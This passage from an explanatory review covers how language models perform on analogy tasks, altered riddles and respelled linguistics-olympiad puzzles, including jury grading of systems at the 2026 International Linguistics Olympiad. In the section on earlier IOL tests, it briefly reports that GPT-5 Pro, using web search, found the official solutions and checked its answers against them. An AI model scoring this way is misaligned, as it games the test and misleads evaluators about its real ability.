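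The human scores are also hard to compare across studies. Hodel and West's students remained highly accurate on the two-letter problems, but Webb and colleagues' online participants averaged only 51.5% on the same set. The students had seen a practice problem with the shuffled alphabet, whereas the online participants' practice problem used neither that alphabet nor any of the six changes. The difference in practice problems or the difference between the two groups of people could explain the gap.

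### Reruns on newer models

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compares 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on simple analogies in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell, these newer models also did poorly compared with people on the unfamiliar versions.

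By late 2026 the best model had almost no trouble left. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models the full set of 1,200 problems in Hodel and West's alphabet, half with one-letter steps and half with two-letter steps:

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
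| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

On problems with two-letter steps, four of the five models scored higher than the online participants, who solved 51.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored nearly twice as high as they did. Even at its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the one-letter problems. A shuffled alphabet is no longer a general obstacle for language models, though some still struggle with it.

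This alphabet has been online since 2023, so the models may have done better because they saw it in training. Long and colleagues tested no other alphabet and no new people. Testing the models on a new alphabet would settle the question of contamination with little effort.

Several models did worst at replacing an out-of-place letter. With two-letter steps, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these problems right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. These scores may be low partly because the models tended to apply a different rule. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten of its two-letter problems of this type, but Webb and colleagues judged that all ten answers followed a valid alternative rule. Nobody has sorted the newer models' errors in this way.

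### Abstract variables inside a language model

Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and others looked inside Llama3-70B, a model whose weights are public, for the process that produces its answers. In Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the task is simpler than a letter-string analogy. Each example has three words and follows one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. The model sees two complete examples and the start of a third:

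- pen cloud pen
- seven rain seven
- fork green …

The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "fork". The researchers drew the words at random, so no association between particular words could help. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time.

The explanation that Yang and colleagues propose involves attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier words while it processes a later one. A large model has thousands of them. Three groups appear to do the work here:

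1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads connect the second "pen" to the first. They pass on where in the example the matching word stood and little about which word it was. The model now represents "pen" as an A.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the ends of the complete examples, where they find an A each time, and predict another A.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads look for the A of the unfinished example and fetch "fork".

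To test this, the researchers copied the activity of individual heads from one prompt into another. The second prompt used the same words in the pattern ABB ("cloud pen pen", "rain seven seven", "green fork …"). The correct answer to both prompts is "fork", which is the first word of the example in the first prompt and the second word in the second prompt. If a head carries only the identity of a word, copying its activity from the second prompt should not change the answer to the first. If the head carries the word's role, the model should follow the ABB pattern in the first prompt and answer "green".

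They measured the effect as

*s* = [*f*\*(green) − *f*\*(fork)] − [*f*(green) − *f*(fork)]

where *f* is the model's score for a word before the copying and *f*\* its score afterwards. A positive *s* means that the model moved towards "green". Small groups of heads in the early and middle layers had this effect, at the positions that the explanation predicts. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example. The heads that mattered for this swap were in later layers.

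They also switched off the heads in each of the three groups, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero each time. When they instead switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same drop. The selected heads are therefore necessary for the task as well as able to change its outcome.

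This is good evidence that language models can do more than recall, because the words were arbitrary and the activity that determined the answer mostly represented their roles. The first two groups of heads did keep some information about the particular words, which might help explain why a model can apply a rule well to some material and badly to other material. But the experiment is narrow. Llama3-70B's training data surely included repeated patterns, so the model may only have had to recognise which of two familiar patterns was present. Inferring a new kind of rule is harder, and an alphabetical step requires more than noticing that two words are the same.

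A high score doesn't guarantee that such a mechanism exists. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. When any word could appear as A or B during training, swapping the internal representation of the role changed the answer to the other pattern's 98% of the time. When every word always had the same role, the swap almost never had this effect, yet the networks scored near the maximum on new problems of the kind they had trained on. They could solve those by learning which words were A's and which were B's. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with larger vocabularies coped.

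### Riddles without a trick

A familiar form can also mislead a model in riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the literal answer is right. The study uses the same method of changing a detail in a familiar problem, but it doesn't test rule induction because the solver is given no examples.

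Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each:

| Solver | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8% of the models' errors on these riddles came from treating them as trick questions. People usually gave the literal answer, even though asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary arguably suggests a catch.

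Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers showed the models the first 40% of each original riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, wording that nearly always comes with a trick gives the trick a high prior, and one changed word is often too little evidence to overcome it.

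Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so they did not test whether checking the details first would help. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, answered 91% of all the questions correctly, and usually switched to a literal answer when the trick was removed.

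## Olympiad puzzles respelled so that knowing the language does not help

### How a linguistics puzzle works

A linguistics olympiad puzzle presents a small sample of a language that contestants are unlikely to know. They work out enough of its grammar to translate something new, and the sheet contains all the information they need. The most common format, which organisers call a Rosetta Stone puzzle, lists words or sentences with their translations. In a Match-Up puzzle, the translations are in random order, so contestants first have to pair them. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 206 languages in the 235 puzzles that the UK Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO) published between 2010 and 2025. Of these languages, 186 appeared only once, so studying any one language would be a poor way to prepare.

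One UKLO puzzle, by Bozhidar Bozhanov, involves the Turkish suffix for "without" described earlier. A shorter puzzle about the same suffix could give these eight pairs and ask for "without soap", where "soap" is *sabun*:

| Meaning | Noun | "Without" form |
|---|---|---|
| tooth | diş | dişsiz |
| sugar | şeker | şekersiz |
| salt | tuz | tuzsuz |
| lemon | limon | limonsuz |
| milk | süt | sütsüz |
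| eye | göz | gözsüz |
| door | kapı | kapısız |
| book | kitap | kitapsız |

Each longer word adds *s*, a vowel and *z* to the noun, so only the vowel needs explaining. Repeating the noun's last vowel, as in the invented plurals, works for *diş*, *tuz*, *süt* and *kapı*, but it gives the incorrect forms *şekersez* and *limonsoz*.

The next step is to sort the nouns by the suffix they take. The suffix vowel is *i* after *e* or *i*, *u* after *o* or *u*, *ü* after *ö* or *ü*, and *ı* after *a* or *ı*. *Limon* and *kitap* both have *i* as their first vowel but take different suffixes, so the last vowel must determine the suffix. The last vowel of *sabun* is *u*, so the answer is *sabunsuz*. A solver who used the first vowel would write *sabunsız*.

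For respelling, it matters that the two vowels in each of the four pairs are made in the same part of the mouth and with the same lip rounding. Speakers make *e* and *i* at the front with unrounded lips, for example, and *o* and *u* at the back with rounded lips.

### LingOly and the no-context test

Someone who speaks Turkish can write *sabunsuz* without looking at the table, and so can many language models. Andrew Bean and colleagues had to deal with this problem when they built LingOly, a 2024 test that consists of 90 UKLO puzzles with 1,133 separate answers. They also gave models the questions without the examples and, as Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *UNVEILING*, describe, reported how much the examples improved on that score:

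improvement = score with the examples − score without them

In the Turkish puzzle, the model would have to translate "without soap" with no table to work from. If it succeeds, it must have known, remembered or guessed the answer.

The subtraction is only a rough correction. It can take away too much, because a model that knows the answer might also have been able to work it out. It can also take away too little, because a model that fails to recall a word on its own might recognise the language once it sees eight pairs, and its knowledge would then count as improvement from the examples.

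Choudhary and colleagues used the no-context test to screen 45 Rosetta Stone puzzles from LingOly. They gave GPT-4o the questions without the examples, read its answers, and dropped 22 puzzles as possibly contaminated. Some of these involved fairly widely spoken languages, such as Nepali, and the puzzles and solutions were all on UKLO's website.

Writing new puzzles also guards against contamination. For modeLing, also from 2024, Nathan Chi and colleagues wrote 48 puzzles in 19 languages that have very little written material. They reported no leakage to OpenAI's models up to GPT-4, but when Choudhary and colleagues ran the no-context test with the newer GPT-4o, they dropped seven of these puzzles too. Some correct answers without examples came from luck, since a model can occasionally build a short translation by stringing together words from the questions. Publication also weakens modeLing's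 protection against contamination for models trained after 2024.

### Early scores and signs of knowledge

LingOly's human figures come from students who sat the UKLO papers. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, compared them with Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the original study, and with o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. For puzzles about word structure, such as the Turkish one, the averages were:

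| Level, from easiest to hardest | Students | Claude 3 Opus | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 44% | 92% | 89% |
| Foundation | 47% | 46% | 71% |
| Intermediate | 54% | 45% | 67% |
| Advanced | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Round 2 | 44% | 25% | 49% |

Stronger students take the harder papers, so the students' scores don't fall from top to bottom. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models because they had to match the answer exactly, while UKLO's marking guidelines allow partial credit.

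On these figures, o1 was already ahead of the average entrant at every level. But most of the puzzles it solved perfectly were about well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. On a puzzle about Afrihili, an invented language with few texts, students averaged 89%, while o1 scored 48% and Claude 3 Opus 31%. In a puzzle about the Georgian alphabet, contestants had to transcribe the country's Georgian name as *Sakartvelo*, but o1 answered "Georgia", which is a correct translation but impossible to derive from the puzzle.

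### Which respellings keep a puzzle solvable

To build the LingOly-TOO test, Khouja and colleagues disguised each puzzle's language by changing its spelling. They replaced each letter with another from the same language, in both the examples and the answers, and left the English unchanged. They also renamed the language "Language X" and removed any background that might identify it.

Swapping letters at random would ruin many puzzles. Here is the Turkish table again in two new spellings. Both change the consonants in the same way, so that the suffix begins with *m* and ends with *p*, but they treat the vowels differently:

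| Meaning | Vowel pairs kept together | Vowels shuffled freely |
|---|---|---|
| tooth | nuz, nuzmup | nüz, nüzmüp |
| sugar | zoşob, zoşobmup | zaşab, zaşabmüp |
| salt | lüp, lüpmüp | lıp, lıpmıp |
| lemon | gutör, gutörmüp | güter, gütermıp |
| milk | mıl, mılmıp | mil, milmip |
| eye | dap, dapmıp | dop, dopmip |
| door | şesi, şesimip | şösu, şösumup |
| book | şules, şulesmip | şülös, şülösmup |

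In the middle column, *e* and *i* become *o* and *u*, *o* and *u* become *ö* and *ü*, and so on. The vowels that belong together still sound alike, and a solver can follow the same steps as before. "Soap" is now *mekür*, and "without soap" is *mekürmüp*.

In the right-hand column, *a* goes with *ü* and *o* goes with *i*. A patient solver could still learn the four pairs as a list, because the table contains all eight vowels. Without the rows for "lemon" and "eye", two vowels would be missing. A solver could still guess in the middle column that *ö* behaves like *ü* and *a* like *ı*, but nothing in the right-hand column would show where *e* and *o* belong.

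Keeping the pairs together leaves 4! = 24 arrangements of the Turkish vowels, compared with 8! = 40,320 if the vowels can be rearranged freely. Khouja and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand for every puzzle. In a Somali puzzle, *t* becomes *d* after *q*, *c* and *x*, which stand for sounds made far back in the mouth or throat. The rules for that puzzle allowed these three letters to be swapped with one another but not with *b* or *n*, and kept *t* and *d* unchanged.

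Some words also had to stay unchanged. Many contestants began a puzzle about Taa, a language of southern Africa, by noticing that *bòkòsè* looks like "box". The researchers kept borrowed words like this whenever recognising them would make a puzzle easier, and they never respelled the names of people, deities or sacred places. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad then checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that each one could still be solved with the same reasoning.

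Respelling changes how a language's words look but keeps its grammar. In the middle column above, the suffix still has *i* after *e* or *i*, and *u* after *o* or *u*, as in Turkish. A model trained on a lot of text about Turkish can't recall *mekür*, but it may still favour the right kind of rule. In the terms used earlier, respelling removes much of the prior knowledge but keeps most of the benefit of training coverage.

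### How the scores work

LingOly-TOO is based on 82 UKLO puzzles with 1,005 answers. Each puzzle has six respelled versions, or fewer if it does not allow six. Including the originals, there are 6,995 question-answer pairs.

Let *L*(*i*, *j*, *k*, *p*) be 1 if the model's answer to part *k* of question *j* in puzzle *i* exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The letter *p* stands for the version of the puzzle, with 0 for the original and 1 to 6 for the respellings. If question *j* has *m* parts, its two scores are

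original(*i*, *j*) = (1/*m*) × Σₖ *L*(*i*, *j*, *k*, 0)

respelled(*i*, *j*) = (1/6*m*) × Σₖ Σₚ *L*(*i*, *j*, *k*, *p*), with *p* running from 1 to 6

The overall scores average these over the *n*ᵢ questions of each puzzle and then over the puzzles:

*M*(original) = (1/82) × Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) × Σⱼ original(*i*, *j*)

*M*(respelled) = (1/82) × Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) × Σⱼ respelled(*i*, *j*)

Every puzzle therefore has the same weight, whether it has three answers or thirty.

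Khouja and colleagues repeated the no-context test to check whether respelling kept knowledge of the language from helping. Without the examples, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on the original puzzles and 0.02 on the respelled ones. Much of that 0.02 was probably guesswork. Excluding answers that were a digit, a single character, or yes or no, GPT-4o scored 0.07 on the original puzzles and 0.01 on the respelled ones.

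### What the models of 2024 and 2025 scored

When the puzzles included their examples, the best models scored about 0.59 on the original versions. The best score on the respelled versions was 0.48, by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On the easier respelled puzzles, from the Breakthrough level, GPT-5 scored 0.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.75, but neither scored above about 0.31 on the harder ones from Round 2.

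Models were also inconsistent. When Khouja and colleagues scored each question by the model's worst result on any version of it, GPT-5's score fell to 0.29. This measure is very strict, because a slip in a single version lowers the question's score. A solver who got a one-part question right 80% of the time, with independent slips, would get all six respellings right only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The low score shows that GPT-5 was unreliable, but not that it failed to find the rules.

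The drop varied widely between languages. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 0.57 for the Italian one. o1 had earned perfect scores on these languages, among others. For a few puzzles, including one on Navajo, some respellings raised the score.

Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers, on a logarithmic scale, to estimate how much text a language has. The drops at the two hardest levels tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. They suggest that a model that can't work out a hard puzzle guesses instead, and guesses better in a language it has seen a lot of. That would also explain why the link is clearest for the hardest puzzles. The number of speakers is a crude measure, though, since some languages with many speakers have little text online.

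No model could have memorised the five unpublished UKLO puzzles from 2025 mentioned earlier. On these puzzles, respelling lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.25 to 0.20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.25 to 0.15, GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09, and o3-mini's from 0.10 to 0.08.

In another experiment, the researchers gave four models respelled puzzles along with the solution steps for the original spelling. All four models improved, and the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.76, so finding the rule was part of the difficulty. The models still missed about a quarter of the answers, so applying a rule to strange words seems to have been hard too, as it was for GPT-4 with rearranged alphabets. But the experiment used only two puzzles, which the researchers had picked because their solutions were short.

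### The trial with 172 people

If people also do worse on respelled puzzles, part of the models' drop may have nothing to do with knowing the language. Khouja and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 172 online participants who all spoke only English and had a university degree. Each participant had between 30 and 45 minutes to solve one of six puzzles written for students aged 10 to 14. A randomly chosen half of the participants got a respelled version. Participants in both groups earned a bonus of £2 for scoring above 50% and £6 for a perfect score.

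The average was 21.7% on the original puzzles and 16.0% on the respelled ones, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. That is about a quarter of the original score. In the table, each human figure is an average over 13 to 15 people, and the model figures are averages over all the models in the study:

| Puzzle | People, original | People, respelled | Models, original | Models, respelled | Random guessing |
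|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.7% | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| Umbrian | 18.7% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| Kabyle | 27.7% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Tariana | 7.1% | 0% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Ligurian | 22.9% | 24.8% | 44.8% | 16.9% | 28.6% |
| Amele | 15.0% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| All | 21.7% | 16.0% | 27.8% | 15.0% | 9.2% |

The models' average fell by 12.8 points, more than twice as much as the human average. In the main text, however, Khouja and colleagues give different figures for the same six puzzles, 0.45 and 0.37, and report that reasoning models lost only 5.8 points. The two sets of figures may average over different models. If the second set is right, respelling lowered the reasoning models' scores about as much as people's, at least on easy puzzles.

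The human result is uncertain. Only half of the participants did better than random guessing, and on the Ligurian puzzle both groups averaged below it. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 4% under one statistical test and 6% under another. The standard error was about three points, so the true human drop could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12 points.

These participants were also beginners, and many said they found the task nearly impossible. Their results can show whether respelling hinders people like them, but not how it affects practised solvers. The two medallists who checked the puzzles disagreed about whether someone new to the language would find the respelled versions harder. Both found these versions disorienting because they remembered the originals.

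### What the drop measures

The human trial helps to separate the effect of losing knowledge of the language from the effect of strange spelling. The participants almost certainly didn't know the languages, so respelling could hide little that they knew. Khouja and colleagues suggest that the odd-looking words made people think the puzzle was harder and try less. People given respelled puzzles did spend somewhat less time on them, but the evidence for this is weak.

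English may also have helped a little with the originals. The Umbrian puzzle included the Latin words *populum* and *urbs*, which resemble "population" and "urban". A language model has no obvious reason to give up because a word looks odd, and unusual spelling may cause it difficulties that people don't have. For these reasons, the 7.1-point difference between 12.8 and 5.7 is not a reliable measure of the effect of knowledge.

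One such difficulty could come from tokens. Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into chunks of one or more characters, with common sequences usually staying in one piece. *Sabun* might be a single token, while *mekür* might become three fragments with boundaries in unhelpful places. Khouja and colleagues tested this explanation with Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model from 2024. They forced it to read the puzzle language one character at a time, either by splitting the text directly or by putting dashes between the letters:

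| How the text is split | Original | Respelled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| One character at a time | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

Having the model read single letters didn't raise its scores on respelled puzzles, so the researchers conclude that bad splitting of words into tokens doesn't explain the drop on its own. But the gap between the original and respelled puzzles shrank, and with dashes it almost disappeared, because scores on the original puzzles fell. This is probably because the model uses familiar chunks to recognise a language it knows. If so, lost knowledge and unfamiliar tokens partly overlap as explanations. However, all of these scores are very low and the model had little practice at reading text in this form, so the experiment is only weak evidence.

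Choudhary and colleagues found that splitting words in the right places does help. They took nine puzzles that models had done poorly on and marked the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, as in *sabun-suz*. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, went from 40% to 100% on a puzzle about Kutenai, a language of western North America, and improved on seven of the other eight. Part of the gain comes from better tokens, but marking the boundaries also makes a puzzle easier. In the Turkish example, the first step is to find the suffix, which the marks would reveal.

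The same study found that models did worse on puzzles with more features of word structure, and better on puzzles whose grammar resembled that of English. Most models solved a puzzle about Mapudungun, where adjectives come before nouns, as in English. None got more than 30% on a similar puzzle about Mixtepec Zapotec, where adjectives come after nouns. Respelling wouldn't remove this kind of advantage, because it doesn't change word order.

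The evidence suggests that a large part of the drop for widely spoken languages occurs because respelling stops models from using what they know of the language. Odd spelling doesn't convincingly explain drops as large as those for Japanese, Finnish and Italian, and respelling reduced GPT-4o's no-context score to nearly zero. For little-known languages, where the drops tend to be smaller, odd spelling could explain much more of the drop.

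### Deleting one example at a time

The 2026 results are for UKLO puzzles in their original spelling. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) gave 53 Rosetta Stone puzzles to three models at their default settings. They scored unanswered puzzles as zero. They also tried a finer version of the no-context test, deleting just one example.

To choose the example, they counted how many questions each deletion would damage. For example *j*, the count is

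*D*(*j*) = the number of questions that involve a word found in example *j* and in no other example

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, "is", and two questions need it, so deleting that example gives *D* = 2. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example whose deletion gave a *D* of at least 1. The researchers deleted the example with the highest *D* and told the models to answer "N/A" if they lacked the information they needed.

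| Solver | Complete puzzle | One key example deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.662 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.293 |
| UKLO entrants, average | 0.484 | not tested |

Gemini 3 Flash scored well above the average entrant and the other two models scored below, though again only the students could earn partial credit. The small drops aren't surprising, because deleting one example leaves most questions intact. The low number of refusals is more informative. GPT-5.4 never declined a puzzle because of a deletion, and Gemini 3 Flash declined only two for that reason.

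Gemini also judged some of the damaged puzzles unsolvable when given them alongside the originals and the answer key. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it judged unsolvable as on the complete puzzle. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the deletion. The cause could be recall of published answers, since UKLO puts its past papers online, or chance variation, since the model tried each version only once.

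The measure treats every word between spaces as a unit, so in the Turkish puzzle it counts *gözsüz* as lost if the only example containing it is removed. But a solver who has *göz* from elsewhere and knows the rule can rebuild *gözsüz*. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this weakness and don't claim to have separated memorisation from knowledge or clever inference. New puzzles are better suited to separating them. Sánchez and colleagues tested frontier models on puzzles from the 2026 international contest, which no model had seen, and found that prior knowledge of some of the languages did not significantly help.

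## The 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, graded by its own jury

### What earlier tests had found

National contests such as UKLO select the teams for the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), which began in 2003 with 36 contestants from six countries. The IOL puts its past problems and solutions online, and researchers have repeatedly turned them into tests for language models.

Early scores were low. *Linguini* (2024) used 894 questions from 160 past problems. The best proprietary model answered 24.05% of them correctly, and the best open model answered 8.84%. IOLBENCH, from early 2025, covered 90 problems, but *LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found copying errors in it. One problem had the wrong tone marks, and another revealed its answers.

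The same group then tested models on 96 more carefully copied problems in *LOBSTER* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025), giving half of the marks for answers and half for stating the rules. The researchers broke each official solution into a checklist of rules, and a small language model counted how many the solver had described. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5. Gemini averaged 0.64 on Turkic languages but only 0.29 on Papuan and 0.25 on South American ones. Giving it a reference grammar of the language made no significant difference, but letting it revise its solution over several rounds helped.

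Other tests from 2025 gave similar results. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, gave models the five individual problems of the 2024 IOL in 15 languages and reported that the models had persistent trouble with reasoning. Soon after the 2025 contest, yongzx (2025), in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on two parts of the team problem, which was about the Nepalese language Camling. Without web search, the model got 8 of 98 items right. With web search it did very well, but it had found the official solutions online, and its output mentioned checking its answers against them. This was one informal trial on a problem meant for four people. Still, the same model fully solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

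Garnham and Shareghi tested whether models do better with more attempts in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?* (2026). They ran three models from 2024 and 2025 on respelled UK puzzles, 32 times each, and combined the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 36.5%, up from an average of 23.4% for a single attempt. IOL gold medallists usually score 65% to 90%, according to the paper, but olympiad markers give partial credit and the paper's scoring did not. For each model, the number of questions it got right at least once was almost twice the number it got right most of the time.

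Sánchez and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the earlier findings as uniformly negative. Majmudar and Filatova had already found that models did better than the average UKLO entrant on most types of puzzle, though the average entrant in a national contest is a much lower standard than an IOL medallist.

### Five secret problems

The 2026 IOL took place in Bucharest in late July. Its 255 contestants came from 46 countries and had six hours for five problems, each worth 20 points:

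- The first was about sounds and spelling in Central Alaskan Yup'ik.
- The second, a Match-Up puzzle, was about colour terms in Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea.
- The third was about sentence structure in Iquito, a language of Peru.
- The fourth was about kinship terms in Sakurabiat, a Brazilian language with about 13 speakers, and included a family tree.
- The fifth was about verb forms in Komnzo, which people speak in the village of Rouku in Papua New Guinea.

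For the IOL-AI Challenge, members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the English version of the problems to a private store. The other organisers and the competing teams never saw it. The problems became 14 tasks, with pictures described in words and the family tree written as structured data.

One of the challenge's two parts was an open competition for small systems, which ran for a month and closed on the day the olympiad began. Each entry had 30 minutes on a single modest graphics processor, without internet access. The organisers wanted to encourage open research, so they set limits that kept out the largest models. The competition drew 731 submissions from 46 teams.

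In the other part, Sánchez and colleagues ran larger existing models themselves, with reasoning effort and output length set to the maximum. They left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because its terms require Anthropic to retain the data, so the results don't include every leading model of mid-2026.

The organisers chose five systems for the jury to grade. Two were Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the two highest automatic scores. Another two were the competition's winner and its eleventh-placed entry, chosen because many of the entries in between had explanations that were meaningless or filled in from a template. The fifth was an ensemble of four mid-size open models. For each task, the organisers compared the four models' answers with the official solution and kept the best one. A real system wouldn't have the official solution, so the ensemble's score is an upper limit on what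 the four models could achieve if each task went to the model that answered it best.

Jury members graded the five systems' solutions in the week after the olympiad, with the same grading schemes they had used for the students. These schemes give marks for correct answers and separate marks for each main rule that a solver states. At least two people graded each problem independently and then settled any differences by discussion, as they do for students. The graders knew that the solutions came from AI systems but not which system had written each one.

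### The jury's scores

| Problem | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Open ensemble | Competition winner | Eleventh place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yup'ik | 18.5 | 13 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Yélî Dnye | 10.5 | 9 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Iquito | 15.5 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sakurabiat | 19 | 13 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Komnzo | 16 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total out of 100 | 79.5 | 60.5 | 20.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

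The lowest score to win gold was 70.0 points. Claude's 79.5 would have put it fourth. Gemini's 60.5 would have won silver, for which the lowest score was 58.4. The ensemble fell well short of the 35.3 needed for an honourable mention, so it did worse than half of the contestants. Both competition systems would have finished in the bottom 5%.

Claude's result is based on one set of answers, and a model's answers vary from run to run. There is some evidence that this set was typical. It had an automatic score of 61.0 before the organisers tidied its formatting, and Claude averaged 60.1 over three runs on the same problems in a separate experiment, also without tidying. Claude was also 9.5 points above the gold line, which leaves room for some disagreement about marks. Gemini was only 2.1 points above the silver line, so a slightly worse run or a stricter juror could have put it below that line.

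Five problems are too few to rank the leading models. Sánchez and colleagues also ran the 2026 models on *Linguini*, and the order was different. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an exact-match score of 33.8%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 33.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 26.9%. Formatting may explain part of Claude's low score, which was 6.9% before the organisers cleaned up its answers.

These figures seem to reflect a much harder standard than the 24.05% of 2024, although the percentages are hardly higher. The 2024 figure corresponds to 215 of the 894 questions. The 2026 figures all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 160, so a model apparently got credit for a problem only if every answer in it was right.

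The jury did not grade any large open models, so they can be compared with proprietary models only on the automatic score. The best of the large open models, Kimi K2.6, scored 45.2, which is 30 points behind Claude but only 7 behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nine of the top ten teams used a compressed Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so the choice of model made little difference. The winner scored 19.8 under automatic grading, against 9.4 for the organisers' own entry with the same model. Much of the improvement came from how the teams ran the model and extracted its answers. Many turned off a default setting that discourages repetition, which is useful in English prose but harmful in a language with words like the Iquito *paapaaja*. Generating several answers and keeping one that recurred added about two points, but additional training on past puzzles didn't help.

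Asking these small models to reason in writing lowered their scores by about 1.6 points on average, whereas written reasoning had improved larger models' results on the UK puzzles. Sánchez and colleagues say the extra text used up the 30 minutes and made the final answer harder to extract. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning is useless for linguistic puzzles.

### Why the automatic scores differ

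The automatic score combines exact match (EM) with a measure called chrF, which gives credit for short sequences of characters that the answer shares with the reference. In the Turkish puzzle described earlier, *sabunsız* would score zero on exact match but fairly high on chrF, because it differs from *sabunsuz* by one letter. The organisers averaged each measure over the tasks and then took the geometric mean:

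score = √(chrF × EM)

For the competition winner, this is √(31.57 × 12.41), or 19.8. For Claude, it is √(82.9 × 68.1), or 75.1.

| System | Jury | Automatic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 | +4.1 |
| Open ensemble | 20.3 | 33.5 | −13.2 |
| Competition winner | 5.9 | 19.8 | −13.9 |
| Eleventh place | 2.5 | 14.6 | −12.1 |

Automatic scoring overrates weak systems because chrF gives credit for copied letters, as in the Ulwa puzzle about the iguana. It also leaves out explanations, which earned strong systems marks from the jury but earned weak systems very little.

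The two scores also weight the problems differently, because the automatic score counts every task equally and the jury gives every problem 20 points. The Sakurabiat problem contributes 23.2 points to Claude's automatic total, more than the jury could award for it. Some of the apparent disagreement about individual problems must come from this difference.

The jury and the automatic score ranked the five systems in the same order. This is encouraging for anyone without access to a jury, but the test was easy because the organisers had picked systems from very different levels. The closest two were five points apart on the automatic score, so the result doesn't show whether that score can rank two systems that are nearly equal.

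Translating from Komnzo into English was the easiest task for the top ten competition entries, but none of them got a single translation into Komnzo exactly right. The larger models averaged about 28.5% on translation into Komnzo. A solver can often translate into English after recognising the verb and one or two endings. To write the Komnzo form, the solver has to choose every part correctly and put the parts in the right order, so an incomplete set of rules is much more likely to fail.

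### What the jury saw in the explanations

The jurors found that students tended to build one compact analysis of a whole problem, while the models more often reasoned task by task. As a result, the models sometimes contradicted themselves. In the earlier Yélî Dnye tasks, for example, Gemini claimed that the language forms nouns for objects by doubling colour terms. When the fourth task asked directly how the language forms its colour terms, Gemini gave the standard answer, that some come from doubling and others from a comparison.

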